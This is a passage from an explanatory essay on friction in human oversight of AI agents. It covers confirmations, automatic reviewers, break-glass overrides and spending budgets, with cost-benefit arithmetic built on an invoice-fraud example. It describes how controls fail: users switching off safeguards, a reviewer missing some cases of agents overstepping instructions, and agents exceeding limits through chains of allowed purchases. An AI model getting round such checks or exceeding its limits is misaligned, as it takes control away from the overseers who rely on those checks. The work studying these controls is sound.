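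Reviewing an override soon after it happens might discourage misuse and catch errors while someone can still correct them. Sweden requires all care providers to review their logs systematically, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs* by IMY, the country's data protection authority. Software can help by picking out unusual cases. Hovind (2025), in *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger*, describes a Norwegian hospital procedure that compares each look-up with the employee's job history and the patient's stays. If an employee opened the record of a patient who had never been on their ward, it would be worth asking why.

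Yeng and colleagues tested machine-learning methods on simulated access logs. When the task was to separate malicious access from ordinary access, 99.8% of the cases that the best methods flagged as malicious were malicious. Real snooping is probably harder to recognise than simulated snooping. The Norwegian audit and the study by Rostad and Edsberg show how review can fail, but neither compared prompt review with slow review or with no review.

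There is better evidence for making an override visible to the person using it. At the Porto hospital, people abandoned many attempts after a warning about the law and its consequences, although some may have tried again. The hospital introduced the warning and the demand for a reason together, so the logs can't show which put people off. Making overrides visible to managers can help them spot gaps in the rules. A monthly count would have shown the hospital that nine in ten attempts came from people its rule left out.

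That count is useful only if someone repairs the rule. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several of the workarounds they had found, and that one group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines. They don't say how large the reduction was, but this is the most direct evidence for any of the four measures, because the hospitals removed a cause and saw fewer workarounds. If a firm's managers often use the emergency release because the director is travelling, the firm should appoint a deputy instead of sending the managers another reminder.

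### An emergency release for the invoice

Break-glass access suits hospitals partly because doctors know they may have to explain later why they opened a record. That can deter snooping, but it won't deter a manager who believes a forged email requesting a payment. The manager expects the review to confirm that the payment was justified, and by the time the review finds the fraud, the fraudster may have taken the money.

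The firm should therefore decide which part of the control it can waive in an emergency. If the director is on a flight, a deputy could approve the payment instead. The firm should still call the supplier on the number already on file, which takes a few minutes and is the step most likely to expose the forgery. If nobody at the supplier answers, the firm could wait or pay the £48,000 into the old account, which a real supplier can usually still use.

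In other emergencies, an engineer may need an agent to shut down a server that is leaking customers' data, and the leak would get worse while the engineer looked for a second approver. The release could then remove the second approval completely, provided that it covers only the shutdown, which the engineer can reverse, and not the deletion of the server's data.

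## When friction is worth its cost

Every control the firm could add to its invoice agent takes up somebody's time, mostly on requests that are perfectly sound. A simple model can show where that time is well spent. Friction pays for itself when

r × D × L > c,

where r is the share of gated actions (those that have to pass the check) that are harmful, D is the rise in the catch rate that the friction brings, L is the loss from one harmful action, and c is the cost of the friction per action. This is Herley's test for security advice, applied to one action at a time.

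Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $50,000, and a typed confirmation raises the share of harmful actions caught by 20 percentage points. The confirmation then saves $10 per action on average. If it takes two minutes of work by a person paid $90 an hour, it costs $3, so it is worth having. But if only one action in 100,000 is harmful, the confirmation saves 10 cents and still costs $3. With these values, it breaks even at about one harmful action in 3,300.

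Whether friction is worth its cost also depends on what other protection exists. If a classifier first blocks 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in its test, only about one in 9,000 of the remaining actions is harmful. The same confirmation then saves about $1.10 per action, which no longer covers its cost.

L should include only the loss that remains after any recovery. A deleted repository that GitHub can restore is a far smaller loss than one it can't. L should also be higher than the financial loss if the firm might not survive it.

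Better design can sometimes improve D and c together. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people decided faster with the single statement of what an action would do than with the log, and the statement may also have helped them catch more harmful requests.

### When people switch the control off

So far, the model assumes that everyone leaves the control on. Suppose instead that a share b of users disable it and lose all protection. If the plain prompt caught a share d of harmful actions, the overall catch rate with friction is

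(1 − b) × (d + D).

Friction catches no more harmful actions than the plain prompt when b = D ÷ (d + D), where b is the share of users who disable the control, d is the share of harmful actions the plain prompt catches, and D is the share friction adds. If the plain prompt catches 10% of harmful actions and friction adds 20 percentage points, the gain in safety vanishes when two thirds of users disable the control. In the $50,000 example, friction stops being worthwhile a little earlier, when about 58% disable it, because the remaining users still spend two minutes on each action.

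Those thresholds assume that nobody would have disabled the plain prompt, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in bypass mode. If a quarter of users would have disabled the plain prompt, three quarters could disable the prompt with added friction before it did worse than the plain one.

People who stop approving each action may still pay attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting the agent can save a long coding task, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already sent.

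It also matters what people switch to. Someone who abandons a typed confirmation for a good classifier may end up better protected than before.

Repetition makes friction less effective and more annoying. People learn to type the phrase without thinking, so D falls, and each extra request gives them another reason to look for the off switch, so b rises. If D halves to 10 points and the plain prompt still catches 10%, the saving in the example falls from $10 to $5 per action, and the firm breaks even when half its users use the off switch, instead of two thirds. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers suggests that the plain prompt also gets worse with repetition, so a firm should compare both designs after weeks of use.

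Annoyance with friction can lead users to grant agents broad permissions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". One user had permanently allowed a command that starts Codex with its safeguards off.

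### Aiming at the few actions that matter

Targeting helps with both problems, because it raises the share of gated actions that are harmful and reduces the number of requests people see. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, and all the harmful ones are irreversible, then one in 800 irreversible actions is harmful. Adding friction to only the irreversible actions would save $12.50 per action at a cost of $3, whereas adding it to every action would save 10 cents per action.

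Real harm won't divide so neatly, and Anthropic had Claude judge which actions were irreversible. But even rough sorting can save a lot of time. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

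At two minutes each, a person would have needed 24 hours to review all 720 actions, but would need only six minutes for the three requests. But in a test on artificial cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the automatic reviewer missed about 10%, and a user who sees only the three requests can't catch what the reviewer misses.

Banks target friction in a similar way when they hold only suspicious payments.

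### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. If that is right, a firm might do better to add friction at the planning stage, but there are other possible explanations for the difference.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful person would refuse few of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it checked.

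People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a user can approve a plan or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. A user may reject two plans and approve the third without having seen anything dangerous.

Other evidence suggests that preferences matter a lot in coding. When Claude Code stops on its own, it does so to offer a choice of approaches 35% of the time and to get approval for an action 11% of the time. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports that when developers didn't adopt code-review comments written by agents, the most common reason was that the design was intentional.

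Refusing a plan also disrupts little, because the agent usually proposes it before doing much work, whereas refusing a command interrupts a task halfway through.

The contrast shows that people are willing to say no to an agent, but not that they would notice a harmful step in a plan. Researchers could test this by planting the same dangerous action in plans and in permission requests and comparing how often people catch it. Even a well-checked plan can leave out the detail that matters. For example, "Pay today's approved invoices" is a sensible plan, but one of those invoices could be forged.

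Checking early can still be worthwhile because it saves time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that compares the time a check takes with the time people would otherwise spend finding an error and having the agent redo its work. In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished in 229 seconds on average with checks along the way, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the earlier checks.

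The extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent made an error early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The simulated agents got only 87.5% to 93% of steps right, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent. Zhou and colleagues counted only time in their model, not harm. They suggest that future systems could require checks on high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

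### Large actions in small pieces

Applying friction only to payments above a certain size creates a loophole. If the firm requires a phone call for payments over £10,000, a fraudster can send five invoices for £9,600 instead of one for £48,000.

An agent can exceed a limit without meaning to, through a series of actions that are each allowed. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. If it makes three purchases of $90, each is within the purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The software can catch this only if it keeps a running total.

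A fraudster who uses five accounts would get around a limit on each account, so the firm should also add up payments by supplier. The software should check the total just before the money leaves, because a total that was under the limit at approval may have grown since.

The problem gets worse when many agents act at once. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk at most $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. A price alert gave them all a reason to buy. Every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

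Mohammadi's remedy is a shared budget. Before each order, the software deducts a cautious estimate of what the company couldn't recover, and it refuses the order if the budget would run out. This kept the company within its limit in every run where the estimates were sound. But it let through only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert, and once the budget ran out, it also held up routine purchases until the next period.

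### The cost of a waiting agent

The $3 in the example covers only the approver's time, but friction may also delay other work. Suppose thirty agents are waiting for the same manager, and friction adds two minutes to the first request. The other 29 agents each wait two minutes longer, for a total of 58 minutes. If an hour's delay to one agent's work costs the firm $10, the total cost of the friction is nearly $13, more than the $10 it saves.

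Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Part of that gap may reflect who chooses auto mode, but it suggests that waiting can substantially reduce output.

Agents can reduce the delay by asking early and doing other work in the meantime. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that sometimes lack information and must ask the same person for it. They proved that ranking each agent's question separately can't always give the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. In simulations, their method, which considers how pairs of tasks delay each other, cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. They assumed that the person always answers correctly, so the model leaves out the effect of a long queue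 on the person's attention.

### When the risk rating is wrong

Targeting friction works only if something identifies the risky actions. The agent could do this itself by weighing the burden of asking against the harm of being wrong. In an example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that diagnoses a fault correctly 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts alone and 5.4 if it asks a person first, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act alone.

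Current models aren't reliable enough at deciding when to ask the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, such as deleting a file permanently or moving it to the trash. All ten asked the user less often when they had to carry out the task than when they only judged a proposed action. One model chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, so it isn't clear what caused the gap.

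The three models that Pochampally tested did much better with clear rules. When a written policy settled whether to ask, they chose correctly at least 97% of the time. A firm should therefore write a rule such as "changing a supplier's bank details always needs a phone call", and have the software enforce it instead of leaving the rating to the agent.

A separate classifier can also be wrong about when to step in. Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions an early version of auto mode missed, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A typed confirmation or a hold triggered by the danger alone would have covered those cases.

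In Mohammadi's simulation, estimates that were too high blocked useful work, which people could see and correct, whereas estimates that were too low led to unnoticed overspending. Rating doubtful actions as risky can therefore make mistakes easier to catch, but with human approvers, too many high ratings bring back the repeated approval requests that targeting was meant to avoid.

### Applying the model to the invoice

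The earlier estimate was one forged £48,000 invoice among 7,500 payment requests a year. Suppose that calling the supplier takes ten minutes, or £6.67 of the manager's time, and catches half of the forgeries the manager would otherwise approve.

| | Call about every payment | Call only when bank details change |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per year | 7,500 | 50 |
| Share of these requests that are forged | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 50 |
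| Expected saving per call | £3.20 | £480 |
| Cost per call | £6.67 | £6.67 |
| Cost per year | £50,000 | £333 |

Calling about every payment would cost more than the forged invoice, but calling only when bank details change is worthwhile, even if the delay costs another £50 each time. If managers skipped half the calls, the saving would still be £240 per request. Copying the account number from the forged email has a D close to zero, so it isn't worth even a few seconds.

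Several quantities in the model are still guesses. Nobody seems to have measured how much typed confirmations, holds or second approvers raise the catch rate for agents' requests, how quickly that gain fades over months of use, or how many users would disable a strong control that rarely appeared. A firm can estimate r from its own records, but those omit harmful requests it never discovered.

The phone call would be worth its ten minutes even if it caught only 1% of forged changes, so these gaps matter little there. They matter much more for a coding agent's everyday commands, where a small error in r or D could change whether the friction is worthwhile.
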